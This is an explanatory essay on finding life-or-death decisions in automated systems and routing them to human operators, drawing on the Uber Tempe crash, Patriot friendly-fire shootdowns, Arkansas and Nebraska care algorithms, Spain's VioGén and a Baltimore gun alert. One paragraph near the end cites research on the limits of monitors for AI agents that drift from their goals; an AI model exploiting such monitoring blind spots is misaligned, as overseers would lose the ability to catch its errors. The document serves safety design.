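# Identifying life-or-death decisions in automated systems and handing them back to a human

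## What makes an automated decision a matter of life or death

An automated decision system is software whose output causes or strongly shapes an action that affects people. Such systems steer cars, sort patients by urgency, rate threats and ration care. Most of their errors do little damage, but some kill people. A decision is critical if an error in it can kill or seriously injure someone before anyone can correct it.

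The designer, which builds the system, and the deployer, which puts it to use, such as a hospital, a police force or a fleet operator, both have to deal with these decisions. Often they hand the critical decisions back to an operator, the person who supervises the system, reviews its output or takes over from it. For that to work, someone has to identify the critical decisions before release and set a trigger, the rule or signal that sends a case to the operator. The handover has to give the operator notice, time and information. The system also needs a fallback, an action it takes by itself if nobody responds.

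### The Tempe crash

Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, died on the night of 18 March 2018 while pushing a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car that struck her was a Volvo on which Uber was testing its own experimental driving system, and the system was in control. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel as the operator. Her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The fullest account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019); the NTSB, or National Transportation Safety Board, is the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents. Its investigators took this sequence from the car's own data:

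| Seconds before impact | Software's classification of Herzberg | Predicted path and system action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No predicted path; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Stationary and travelling along the next lane by turns |
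| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; plan to steer around |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; emergency registered, braking held back |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alert sounds; plan to slow gradually |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not use her movement to predict her path. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. So for about four seconds, it registered a woman walking across the road as a series of new objects, none on a collision course with the car. Uber had not designed the system to account for people crossing away from crosswalks, although its test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times and its operators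 routinely encountered such pedestrians.

Uber's rules for emergencies determined what the car did in the last 1.2 seconds. The company defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. When the system detected one, it withheld braking for one second. Uber wanted to keep false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres, and it expected the operator to step in, but nothing alerted her when that second began. After that second, the car would brake if braking within the limits could still prevent a crash. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow gradually, without braking hard to reduce the force of the impact. At the permitted rate of build-up, the system needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum braking, longer than the 1.2 seconds left when it detected the emergency.

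The Volvo also had factory-fitted emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brake module could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk, assuming ideal sensors. The factory braking avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three.

(Some accounts put the emergency at 1.3 seconds before impact and state that the car could not alert its operator. Both details come from the NTSB's *Preliminary Report* of May 2018, and the final report supersedes them.)

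Video from inside the car showed Vasquez looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads, and 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. According to her phone records, she was streaming a television show. She looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to detect Herzberg and start a response that prevented the crash. It named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing causes it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to watch a reliable machine less carefully over time. Uber had cameras pointing at its operators, but supervisors rarely checked the video. About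 five months before the crash, Uber had also taken the second employee out of its test cars.

The NTSB does not assign blame, so that question went to prosecutors. The Maricopa County Attorney's Office had worked with Uber before and passed the charging decision to neighbouring Yavapai County. Its county attorney, Polk (2019), wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation", gave no reasons, and sent the case back for further review. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber settled with Herzberg's family. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023). Her lawyers disputed part of the story, saying she had been looking at a work messaging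 program on a company phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat.

This case raises four questions that apply to any automated system that can kill: whether anyone recognised the decision as critical, whether anything signalled it when it arose, whether the person could act, and who was held responsible for the result. Uber had given hard braking special treatment, but mainly because needless braking could cause harm. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to act on it, although an attentive operator could have acted on what she saw through the windscreen. Uber paid a settlement, and the operator was left with a criminal record.

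### Severity, reversibility and time

A decision is critical because of what its error can do, whether anyone can undo it, and how long they have.

Severity means the worst harm that a plausible error could cause. The average outcome is a poor guide to severity because a system may be harmless in nearly every case and lethal in one. The chance of error affects how urgently a designer should work on the problem, but a low chance does not make the decision less critical.

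Whether a decision can be reversed depends on the circumstances as much as on the type of decision. An agency that wrongly refuses a payment can usually pay it later, but a person who needed the money for insulin may die before it arrives.

An error leaves enough time for correction only if a person can notice it, understand it and act before it causes harm. No fixed number of seconds is always enough, because a driver who is reading may need longer than one who is watching the road. When the car first misclassified Herzberg, there was still time to correct the mistake, but the NTSB judged that by the time Vasquez looked up, about a second before impact, she could no longer avoid the collision. A designer who looks only for the obviously dangerous decision, in this case whether to brake, will miss the earlier, more routine classification decisions that used up the time.

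Software that only recommends an action can also make life-or-death decisions. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) examines AI Clinician, a system that recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for intensive-care patients with sepsis, about a fifth of whom die within 90 days. The software reads 48 variables from the electronic record, assigns the patient to one of 750 states and recommends treatment over a four-hour window. A clinician decides whether to follow the recommendation. Because the record is incomplete, the software may recommend more fluid for a patient when a doctor at the bedside can see that the patient already has too much.

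The safety of the recommendation depends on what the doctor does with it. Burton and colleagues point out that clinicians can either form their own opinion every time, which makes the software less useful, or accept its output blindly, in which case it is no longer advisory. People under pressure tend to accept it blindly. This tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it is called automation bias. Where this bias is strong, a wrong recommendation has much the same effect as a wrong command.

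A ranking can cause a death even less visibly. If software orders the patients waiting in an emergency department and puts a man with a heart attack fortieth, he may die before his turn comes, even though neither the software nor a clinician refused him care.

Defaults and silences are even harder to spot, because they leave no output for anyone to review. The Tempe crash involved both. The car's factory braking switched off whenever Uber's system came on, so nobody had to make that choice on the night of the crash. Uber had also designed its system to give no alert during the second when it suppressed braking. In effect, Uber's engineers had made both decisions months or years earlier, for every pedestrian the car would encounter.

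### Three meanings of "responsibility"

The question of who was responsible for Herzberg's death can mean several things. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) distinguish them in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, using a scheme that goes back to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. The first meaning is causal. The car's software was a cause of the death, but in their view software cannot owe moral duties or deserve blame, because it cannot choose to act otherwise. It also cannot owe legal duties or be liable, because no legal system counts it as a person. Three further meanings matter for people and organisations when a system hands over a decision.

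Having the task means that the job belongs to one's role. Porter and colleagues hold that a task should be clear, suited to its context, achievable, and free of conflict with the person's other duties. They give instantaneous human takeover of a self-driving vehicle as an example of an unrealistic one. Uber's arrangement was weak on conflict as well. Once the second employee had gone, the remaining operator had to watch the road and also look away from it to log events on a tablet. (The tablet's data show that Vasquez was not using it just before the crash.)

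A person is accountable for an outcome if others can justly blame them for it. Burton and colleagues say this requires that the person had relevant control over the action and relevant knowledge of it and its likely consequences. A person who lacked that knowledge through negligence can still be blamed, which is why looking away did not clear Vasquez.

Someone is legally liable if a court can punish them or order them to pay. A person can be liable without being to blame, or the reverse. Burton and colleagues warn of cases in which a system is so complex that the law requires nobody to compensate the injured.

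All three can fall to the same person at different times. Vasquez took on the task when she engaged the system, some 19 minutes before the crash. Her real chance to change the outcome came about 3.9 seconds before impact, when the car came out of a bend and an attentive driver would normally have been able to see Herzberg. Arizona law required drivers to take due care throughout, and she was sentenced five years after the crash.

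If a car lets its driver read until it asks for help, the task of driving passes to her when the alert sounds. She can't fairly be blamed until she has had time to understand what is happening, but she may have been legally liable since the start of the journey if the law counts whoever sits behind the wheel as the driver. If the car crashed in the first second after the alert, she would have the task and perhaps the liability but no real control. Operators in that position can end up blamed for a designer's choices.

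### Approving, supervising and standing by

How much a person can do about a critical decision depends heavily on which of three roles the deployer has given them.

Some operators, such as a clinician using AI Clinician, must approve each action before it happens. If they aren't paying attention, the first effect is a delay rather than harm, but the danger is that they will approve an action without thinking about it.

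A supervisor watches the system act and may intervene. If the supervisor does nothing, the system carries on. The supervisor has to notice an error unprompted, often only because something expected, such as a car beginning to slow, has not happened.

The third kind of operator is on call and may do other things until the system alerts them. This role depends entirely on the software detecting the problem, because otherwise it will not alert the operator.

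The standard scale of driving automation, published by the engineering society SAE International, runs from level zero to level five and separates the last two roles between levels two and three. Chesterman (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and The Problem of Autonomy*, calls this an inflection point. At level two the driver must monitor the road continuously. At level three the driver may look elsewhere but must respond to a request to intervene. He writes that the Uber car was in theory at level two, but its operator behaved as though it were at level three. She was waiting for the system to alert her, and it gave her 0.2 seconds' notice.

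The evidence on supervision suggests that the problem goes beyond one distracted employee. The NTSB reviewed research on operators in air traffic control, aviation and industrial monitoring and concluded that people are very poor at watching automation for failures. They also detect failures less well when failures are rare, so making a system more reliable can make its supervisor worse at catching the failures that remain. Vasquez had completed the test route 73 times with the system driving.

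The same role has continued to fail in consumer cars. In March 2026 the NTSB (2026) reported on fatal crashes in San Antonio and Philadelphia involving Ford's partial automation. Neither the driver nor the system braked or steered in the moments before impact in either crash. In San Antonio, the car was in hands-free mode when it hit a stationary vehicle at 74.7 mph. The investigators listed alcohol-impaired driving among the safety issues, so inattention to the automation may not fully explain the crashes, but they also listed the limitations of driver-monitoring systems.

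In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate the work they know how to automate and leave people the rest, which tends to be the rare, hard cases. Automation also takes away the routine practice that kept people able to handle those cases. Training can replace some of that practice. Uber gave its operators at least three weeks of training, including closed-course exercises with motorised dummies standing in for pedestrians. But a few exercises are a poor substitute for daily driving. People who approve automated recommendations lose practice too. When a recommended dose is wrong, a doctor who has accepted the recommendations for a year will have had little recent practice choosing doses herself.

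## How earlier systems missed the critical moment

The Tempe crash unfolded in less than six seconds. US missile crews also had little time when they shot down two allied aircraft in 2003. Officials in Arkansas and Spain had weeks to correct an automated decision, but people were still harmed. Armed police came to a school near Baltimore even after staff had corrected the machine.

### Patriot missiles, 2003

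Patriot is a US Army air defence system. Its radar tracks objects, its computer classifies them, and a crew decides whether to launch a missile. During the invasion of Iraq, crews were assigned to stop ballistic missiles, not aircraft, but they could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. In the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the board of inquiry found that Patriot's computer recognised hostile missiles by their flight profile and a few other characteristics. The programmed criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado met these criteria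 when it began its descent, and the Patriot crew's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them.

The crew's one available check was to send the object an identification signal, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. They got no reply. The Tornado's equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The crew could also have tried a simpler, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

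The computer had also used the lack of a reply as one of its criteria for classifying the object as a missile, so the crew were largely checking its classification against the same evidence.

Official accounts differ on how long the crew had. The British inquiry put it at about one minute. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review for the US Army Research Laboratory, gives less than ten seconds. The inquiry's figure is probably better, because the board interviewed witnesses and had the aircraft's data recorder, while Hawley mentions his in passing. FlightGlobal, an aviation news outlet, reported a little under a minute and said the crew was monitoring up to 50 tracks.

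The inquiry found that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, so waiting would probably have saved the aircraft. But the army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their exercises had not focused on recognising false alarms.

Eleven days later, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot flying an F/A-18 near Karbala in Iraq. This time several people had looked at the track. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the aircraft for a missile and notified a command centre, which made the same mistake, as did a second battery seconds later. Each report made the other crews more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch. The published summary did not explain why all three made this mistake. Three matching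 reports are strong evidence only if their errors would be independent, but these crews were using the same kind of system and hearing each other's conclusions.

Patriot did its intended job well. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that the batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight clear successes and one probable success. The Board described the operating method as largely automatic, which suits a heavy missile attack. But during the 30-day campaign, coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights in the same airspace as those nine missiles.

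US Patriot batteries fired on only eleven targets in the whole campaign, and two of them were friendly, or nearly one in five. Measured against all 41,000 flights, the error rate was about one in 20,000, which could look excellent in a test. The designers had concentrated on whether Patriot could hit a missile, but the harder task in Iraq was deciding whether an object was a missile.

The army had evidence of this weakness before the war. Hawley reports that a series of operational tests had shown the computer misclassifying tracks. Software upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and crew training never covered it. The army assumed that operators would make up for the computer's errors, but nobody tested whether they could. Someone should have asked whether a crew, with only the information and time it would have in combat, could pick out a friendly aircraft that the computer had labelled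 a missile. An exercise with a few deliberately wrong labels would have largely answered that question.

After the war, the army tested new software and a new command arrangement meant to correct the problem, but Hawley's team found that friendly-fire incidents like those of 2003 were still far too frequent in the test.

US investigators did not blame the crews, and Central Command took no disciplinary action over White's death. Following the rules had led the crew to the wrong decision. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported the investigators' finding that the Tornado had been shot down in accordance with existing procedures and rules of engagement.

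### Home-care hours in Arkansas

Until January 2016, nurses in Arkansas decided how many hours of home help each disabled adult would get under Medicaid, the public health insurance for Americans on low incomes. The state then gave the decision to an algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups (RUGs). The Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information* calls it an objective tool for allocating hours. State officials argued that the nurses' discretion had left room for favouritism and arbitrary decisions, though people in the programme said they had seen no evidence of that.

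An assessor visited each person and filled in a long questionnaire. The algorithm used about 60 of the answers to sort people into categories through a kind of flowchart, and the state assigned a number of hours to each category. For some people, scoring three instead of four on a single item meant losing dozens of hours a month.

The department used the algorithm to share out a budget, but the results determined whether people in the programme would have someone to get them out of bed, feed them or take them to the toilet. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and uses a wheelchair, went from 56 hours of care a week to 32, although her condition had not improved. Ethel Jacobs was 90, bed-ridden and fed through a tube, and had advanced dementia. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts* (2016) reported that the algorithm cut her care from 46 hours to 35 and that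 47 percent of participants lost hours. Officials said that a substantial share of people had gained hours.

Legal Aid of Arkansas wrote in *Seven Individuals with Disabilities Continue the Legal Fight* (2017) that seven clients had lost an average of 43 percent of their care, and that they had sat in their own waste, gone without meals and risked falls. One person told the organisation that the cut had put them in hospital. Legal Aid represented people who had lost care, so this is one side's account. It did not report a death, but a bedridden person left alone without food or help can die.

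The assessors could see all this, but they no longer had the authority to act on it. Kevin De Liban, the Legal Aid lawyer who brought the cases, recalled nurses telling people, "It's not me; it's the computer." Appeals were hard to win without knowing what went into the calculation. At one stage De Liban counted nine successes among 196 appeals, and most of the nine were by Legal Aid clients arguing about procedure.

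The calculation was also wrong for some people. During the federal case, De Liban asked Brant Fries, the University of Michigan professor who developed the method, to work out Jacobs's category from her answers, and his result did not match the state's. The software vendor had used a version of the algorithm that left out diabetes problems. The state restored Jacobs's hours. Fries later reported to the state that the omission had disadvantaged about 19 percent of beneficiaries. He did not consider it an error, because New York used the same version and he thought the choice between the two versions was marginal.

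The vendor had also coded cerebral palsy incorrectly, which produced wrong results for hundreds of people and in most cases lowered their hours. The company admitted the mistake.

The courts intervened several times, mostly over how the state had introduced the algorithm:

- In July 2016 a federal judge barred the state from reducing Jacobs's care while her case continued, but declined to stop the assessments in general, as Justia's *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* records. The judge later found that the state had not given people adequate notice of the change.
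- In February 2017 a state court temporarily protected the seven other plaintiffs. The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld that order and agreed that they faced irreparable harm, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*.
- In May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen barred the state from using the algorithm for anyone until it had adopted the rule properly. The department proposed an emergency rule, and a legislative council approved it the same week, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018).
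- A contempt order against the department followed, and the state supreme court overturned it. The chief justice dissented, writing that the department appeared to have got round the ban by going to the legislature, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported.

None of these rulings decided how many hours a person needed. But a finding of irreparable harm means money paid later could not make up for the loss. The state could have considered that risk before January 2016 by asking what would happen to each person in the first week after a mistaken cut. For someone in Jacobs's condition, the answer would have shown that the decision was critical.

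Arkansas could also have introduced the system more safely. Fries says he recommends that people keep their existing hours or move to the new ones gradually, and that staff have some room to adjust the result. He says Arkansas officials did not listen.

Nebraska has since faced a similar dispute over a tool from interRAI, the research organisation that Fries leads. KFF Health News' *Nebraska Pioneers AI Program To Remove Medicaid Funding For Residents With Disabilities* (2026) reported that the tool had cut funding for almost 900 people. Legal Aid of Nebraska's *Nebraskan with Disabilities, Backed by Four Nonprofits, Sues State* (2026) announced a lawsuit alleging that the state is using an algorithm to cut home care for many people with intellectual and developmental disabilities. By the end of January the state had closed 107 appeals, none of which led to a reversal at a hearing. The state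 said it had adjusted some results before hearings, so the count understates how often people got a correction. In April the legislature passed a bill requiring a supervisor to review assessments that come out lower than before, so a person would check the riskier changes without anyone having to appeal.

### Risk ratings for victims of domestic violence in Spain

VioGén, which Spain introduced in 2007, helps police decide how much protection to give a woman who has reported violence by a partner or former partner. After interviewing her, an officer answers yes-or-no questions, 35 of them in one case from 2022. The software gives some answers more weight than others and produces a rating. For most of its history, the system had five possible ratings, from negligible to extreme. An extreme rating meant that police watched the woman around the clock, while a negligible one meant that she mainly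 got follow-up calls.

The designers wanted to predict repeat attacks and help police focus where the danger was greatest. A commander in Seville said that his area received about 20 new cases a day and could not protect everyone, so a low risk rating also lowered a woman's priority for protection.

The New York Times' *An Algorithm Told Police She Was Safe. Then Her Husband Killed Her* (2024) describes the case of Lobna Hemid, whose husband beat her with a piece of a broken shoe rack in January 2022. She was tired during the police interview and wanted to get home. Neighbours who had heard her screams said the police never spoke to them. VioGén rated her risk as low, the police accepted the rating, and her husband was free the next day. She won a restraining order, but her family and friends said he largely ignored it. When her brother-in-law asked her lawyer for help, the lawyer said the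 police would do nothing because of the low score. Her husband stabbed her to death seven weeks after the assessment.

Judges also used the ratings. In 2016 one refused Stefany González Escarraman a restraining order, citing her negligible risk rating and her husband's lack of a criminal record. Her husband killed her about a month later, and in 2020 her family won a case against the state. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* describes a judge who relied partly on a low rating when he refused to bar a father from seeing his two daughters. The father killed them in 2018. In both cases a rating made to help police allocate protection also influenced a court's decision, so the court was a weaker check on the police than it appeared.

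Between 2007 and 2024, current or former partners killed at least 247 women whom police had assessed with VioGén. The New York Times found the risk ratings of 98 of the victims in judicial reports, and 55 had been rated low or negligible. The interior ministry objected that some of the killings came more than a year after the first assessment and that a different partner committed others, which is a fair reason not to treat all 55 as failed predictions.

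The figures are also evidence that the ratings were useful. In 2024 about 83 percent of active cases were in the lower-risk group, compared with 56 percent of the 98 victims. If the 83 percent was typical of earlier years and the 98 victims were typical of all those killed, a woman with a medium or higher rating was nearly four times as likely to be killed as a woman with a lower one. The difference may have been greater without protection, because women with higher ratings received more of it. But the lower-risk group was so large that it still included more than half of the victims.

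Other evidence points the same way but is hard to weigh. Government figures show repeat attacks falling from 40 percent of cases to about 15 percent. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much of that fall came from the software and how much from the patrols, follow-up calls and other measures around it. Homicide is also very hard to predict because it follows only about 0.03 percent of reports. In The Markup's *Police Are Looking to Algorithms to Predict Domestic Violence* (2022), the criminologist Juanjo Medina Ariza called the published research relatively positive, but critics pointed out that people working on the tool had done it. According to the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*, the ministry did not take up a 2018 offer of a free, confidential audit from Eticas, a group that examines algorithms.

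Police could overrule the software, but officials told The New York Times that officers kept its rating about 95 percent of the time. Eticas found the same figure in limited data. This does not prove automation bias, since officers should accept a rating when it is right. Measuring the bias would require finding cases where the officer had good reason to doubt the rating and counting how often the officer kept it. Still, accepting a low rating was easier for a busy officer, and in some places one officer was responsible for more than 100 women.

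Before release, the ministry should have asked how many women with a low rating would be attacked again, and what police would do for them in the meantime. The answer is partly known from the ministry's own later figures, in which about 14 percent of women with a low rating and 8 percent of those with a negligible one reported further harm. Given the 14 percent rate, a low rating was a poor reason to send a woman home without protection.

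Spain has since revised the system, introducing VioGén 2 in October 2024 and a new police protocol on 1 July 2025, according to its Ministry of Territorial Policy (2025). The changes included a revised algorithm and better connections between databases. The ministry said the protocol also abolished the lowest rating, "no appreciable risk", leaving low, medium, high and extreme. Officials had faced questions about the system's effectiveness before the overhaul, The New York Times reported. Removing the lowest rating is an improvement, but the low rating, which Hemid received, remains.

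### A gun alert in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, a gun detector at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, wrongly flagged a crisp packet as a firearm. The system, made by Omnilert, searches video from school cameras for guns and sends suspicious images to people to check. Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, had been eating crisps outside the school after football practice.

The principal, Katie Smith, told families in a letter that staff in the school district's security department had quickly reviewed the alert, confirmed that there was no weapon and cancelled it. Smith had also received the alert, but did not realise that they had cancelled it. She contacted the school's police officer, who called the local precinct for support. Officers arrived with their guns drawn, handcuffed Allen and searched him, but found no weapon.

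Omnilert said afterwards that the process had worked as intended, because the software had flagged an object and people had checked it. The image review did work as intended, but the same alert also started a police response, which the cancellation did not stop. Nobody fired, but a sudden movement by a frightened teenager could have led to a death before anyone explained the mistake.

The district would have discovered this danger if it had asked who else might already be acting on an alert when a reviewer rejected it, and how those people would learn that it was false. A rehearsal with a harmless object would have tested the whole chain, including the telephone calls. Measuring the detector's accuracy would not have tested that chain, and even a much more accurate detector will sometimes be wrong.

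### What the four cases have in common

All of these failures are on record because someone was killed, was handcuffed or filed a lawsuit, so they can show how a safeguard fails but not how often. In *Death by AI* (2026), Tuovinen searched three public incident databases for deaths and near-deaths linked to AI and found more than 50 incidents in the robots category alone. He warns that his survey is not exhaustive and that the role of AI is unclear in many cases. For example, it was often uncertain whether a Tesla's Autopilot was on when the car crashed.

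Such databases seldom record averted disasters. If a police officer raises a woman's risk rating and nobody attacks her, the file can't show whether the officer saved her life or took an unnecessary precaution. A nurse who restores a patient's care hours leaves even less of a record. These four cases therefore can't show whether people catch most of a machine's dangerous errors or very few. The cases also don't establish that automation did worse than the people it replaced, who also misjudged threats, rationed care unevenly and sent women home to violent husbands.

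The right question also looks more obvious in hindsight than it was at the time. A designer starting from nothing would have to ask many such questions, and most would reveal no danger. But in each case the deployer had put a person somewhere in the process, and the table shows why that was not enough.

| Pattern | Case | What the output was meant to be | What it decided in effect | What became of the human check |
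|---|---|---|---|---|
| No time to overrule | Patriot | A threat for the crew to confirm | Whether to shoot down an aircraft | The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute at most and no independent information |
| Stakes not recognised | Arkansas | A fair share of a care budget | Whether someone would be there to feed and move a disabled person | Nurses lost the authority to change the hours |
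| A low score read as safety | VioGén | A guide to where police effort should go | Which women would go largely without protection | Police kept about 95 percent of ratings, and some judges relied on them |
| A correct human answer that stopped nothing | Baltimore County | A request to check an image | Whether armed police would confront a student | Reviewers cancelled the alert, but the principal acted on it |

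## Listing and grading the decisions before release

In each of the earlier failures, asking the right question before release would probably have exposed the danger. Nobody can know in advance which question that is, so a designer has to ask the same few questions about everything the system produces. The hospital, police force or ambulance service deploying the system has to take part, because only it knows what its staff will do in response to the output.

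A hypothetical ambulance service receives 2,000 emergency calls a day. Call-takers question the callers and type notes. A sorting tool reads the notes and the caller's location, gives each call an urgency band, and links calls that seem to concern the same incident. Dispatchers watch a screen of open calls and send crews to the most urgent. The contract for the tool lists only one decision, the urgency band, but the tool makes many others.

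### The listing procedure

1. List every output. Include defaults, such as the band a call gets when the notes are blank, and silences, such as the absence of an alert while a waiting patient gets worse.
2. Trace each output to an action. Follow it past the screen until somebody does something to a person or fails to.
3. Name the worst credible outcome. An outcome is credible if it has happened in a similar service, or if experienced staff can explain how it would happen.
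4. Estimate how long the error would take to cause harm, and whether anyone could undo it.
5. Ask who could notice the error in that time, what they would see, and whether they would have the authority to act. Write down the evidence. "The dispatcher will spot it" is a guess until someone has tried it.
6. Grade the decision.
7. Enter it in the decision register.

Three grades are enough for most systems. The highest is critical, as defined earlier. A decision is serious if an error could do lasting harm but a check that someone has tested leaves time to put it right. Everything else is minor. (A legal risk class usually covers a whole system, so it can't replace these grades.)

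The decision register lists each decision the system makes, with its grade, trigger, fallback and responsible person. The trigger and fallback may be blank at first, but a critical decision with a blank entry is a reason not to release the system. The register should also record why each decision got its grade, so that someone can challenge the reasoning later. Entries need reopening when the system's use changes. VioGén's ratings, for example, needed a new entry once Spanish judges began to rely on them.

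Here are five of the ambulance tool's decisions:

| Output | What follows | Worst credible outcome | Time to harm, and whether anyone can undo it | Who could notice | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency band | Dispatchers send crews to the higher bands first | A patient with a heart attack waits behind people with sprains | Minutes; no | The call-taker, if she compares the band with what she heard | Critical |
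| "Mark as duplicate call" | The call closes and leaves the dispatchers' screen | A second patient gets no ambulance | Minutes; no | Nobody, unless the caller rings again | Critical |
| No change of band while a call waits | The call keeps its place in the queue | A patient stops breathing while waiting | Minutes; no | The caller, who cannot see the queue | Critical |
| Time slot for a planned hospital journey | A driver collects the patient the next day | A patient misses dialysis | A day or more; yes, with another vehicle | The transport office, which rings every patient the evening before and has a record of catching mistakes | Serious |
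| Code for the monthly statistics | An analyst counts calls by type | A misleading report | Weeks; yes | The analyst | Minor |

Marking duplicate calls can be a life-or-death decision, though it looks like clerical work. A motorway crash may bring in thirty calls, and linking them frees the call-takers for other people. Suppose, though, that two residents of the same tower block collapse within a few minutes of each other. The second caller gives the same address and much the same description, so the tool links the calls and closes the second one. A crew goes to the fourth floor but not the ninth. The caller on the ninth floor believes help is coming. If he rings again, the tool will probably close that call too, because it will match the earlier ones even more closely.

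Even a highly accurate tool can be dangerous. Suppose it marks a tenth of all calls as duplicates, or 200 a day, and is right about 99.5 percent of them. It then wrongly closes one call a day. If one in twenty of those callers is with a dying patient, the service leaves a dying patient without help about 18 times a year.

Having more people or programs review the same data may not help either. In *The Ineliminable Anchor*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) show that if two cases leave identical records but need different verdicts, a monitor that reads only the record cannot get both right, and adding more such monitors doesn't help. Their argument concerns AI agents that may drift from their goals, but it also applies to the tower block, where two calls about one patient and two calls about two patients can leave the same address and words. The missing fact has to come from outside the record,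 for instance from asking the caller which flat he is in. Li and colleagues also recommend checking before irreversible actions, which here means asking before the call closes.

### How aviation grades failures

Aircraft makers have graded failures for decades. They list the ways in which each function could fail and grade each failure by its effect on the aircraft and the people aboard. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, uses four main grades, and each of the upper three has a maximum rate:

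| Grade | Effect | Maximum rate |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight | No strict limit |
| Major | Less control or redundancy, or more work for the crew | One in 100,000 flight hours |
| Hazardous | A large loss of safety margin, with possible serious or fatal injuries to a few people | One in 10 million flight hours |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About one in a billion flight hours |

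A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take more than 300 years to fly a billion hours. Testing alone can't demonstrate a rate of one failure per billion hours, so manufacturers also rely on analysis and duplicate parts. The failure of any single part must not cause a catastrophic failure, however reliable that part is.

The grade also determines how thoroughly the manufacturer must analyze a failure. Failures graded hazardous or catastrophic require two further studies. A failure modes and effects analysis starts from each part and traces the effects of its failure. A fault tree starts from the accident and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. A manufacturer that grades a failure too low can therefore skip the studies that would have exposed the mistake.

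### ISO 26262 and the driver who is expected to recover

ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, builds the human response into the grade. An analyst imagines a malfunction in a particular driving situation and gives it three scores:

- Severity runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, life-threatening or fatal injuries.
- Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and measures how often the vehicle is in that situation. E4 means more than about a tenth of driving time.
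- Controllability runs from C0 to C3. At C1, at least 99 percent of drivers or other road users could avoid the harm, and at C2 at least 90 percent could. At C3 fewer than 90 percent could.

A table in the standard converts the scores into a grade from A to D, with D the strictest. If none of the scores is zero, adding them gives the same result as the table: 10 is D, 9 is C, 8 is B and 7 is A. Below that, the standard requires only ordinary quality management. For a malfunction that could kill someone in a common driving situation, the grade depends entirely on what the analyst believes about drivers:

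| Belief about drivers | Scores | Sum | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 90 percent could avoid the harm | S3, E4, C3 | 10 | D |
| At least 90 percent could | S3, E4, C2 | 9 | C |
| At least 99 percent could | S3, E4, C1 | 8 | B |
| Drivers in general could | S3, E4, C0 | Not added | Quality management only |

The malfunction and the possible death are the same in every row. In a rarer situation, one that takes up less than 1 percent of driving time (E2), the sum falls from 8 to 6 when the analyst changes C3 to C1, and the malfunction is no longer on the list of graded hazards.

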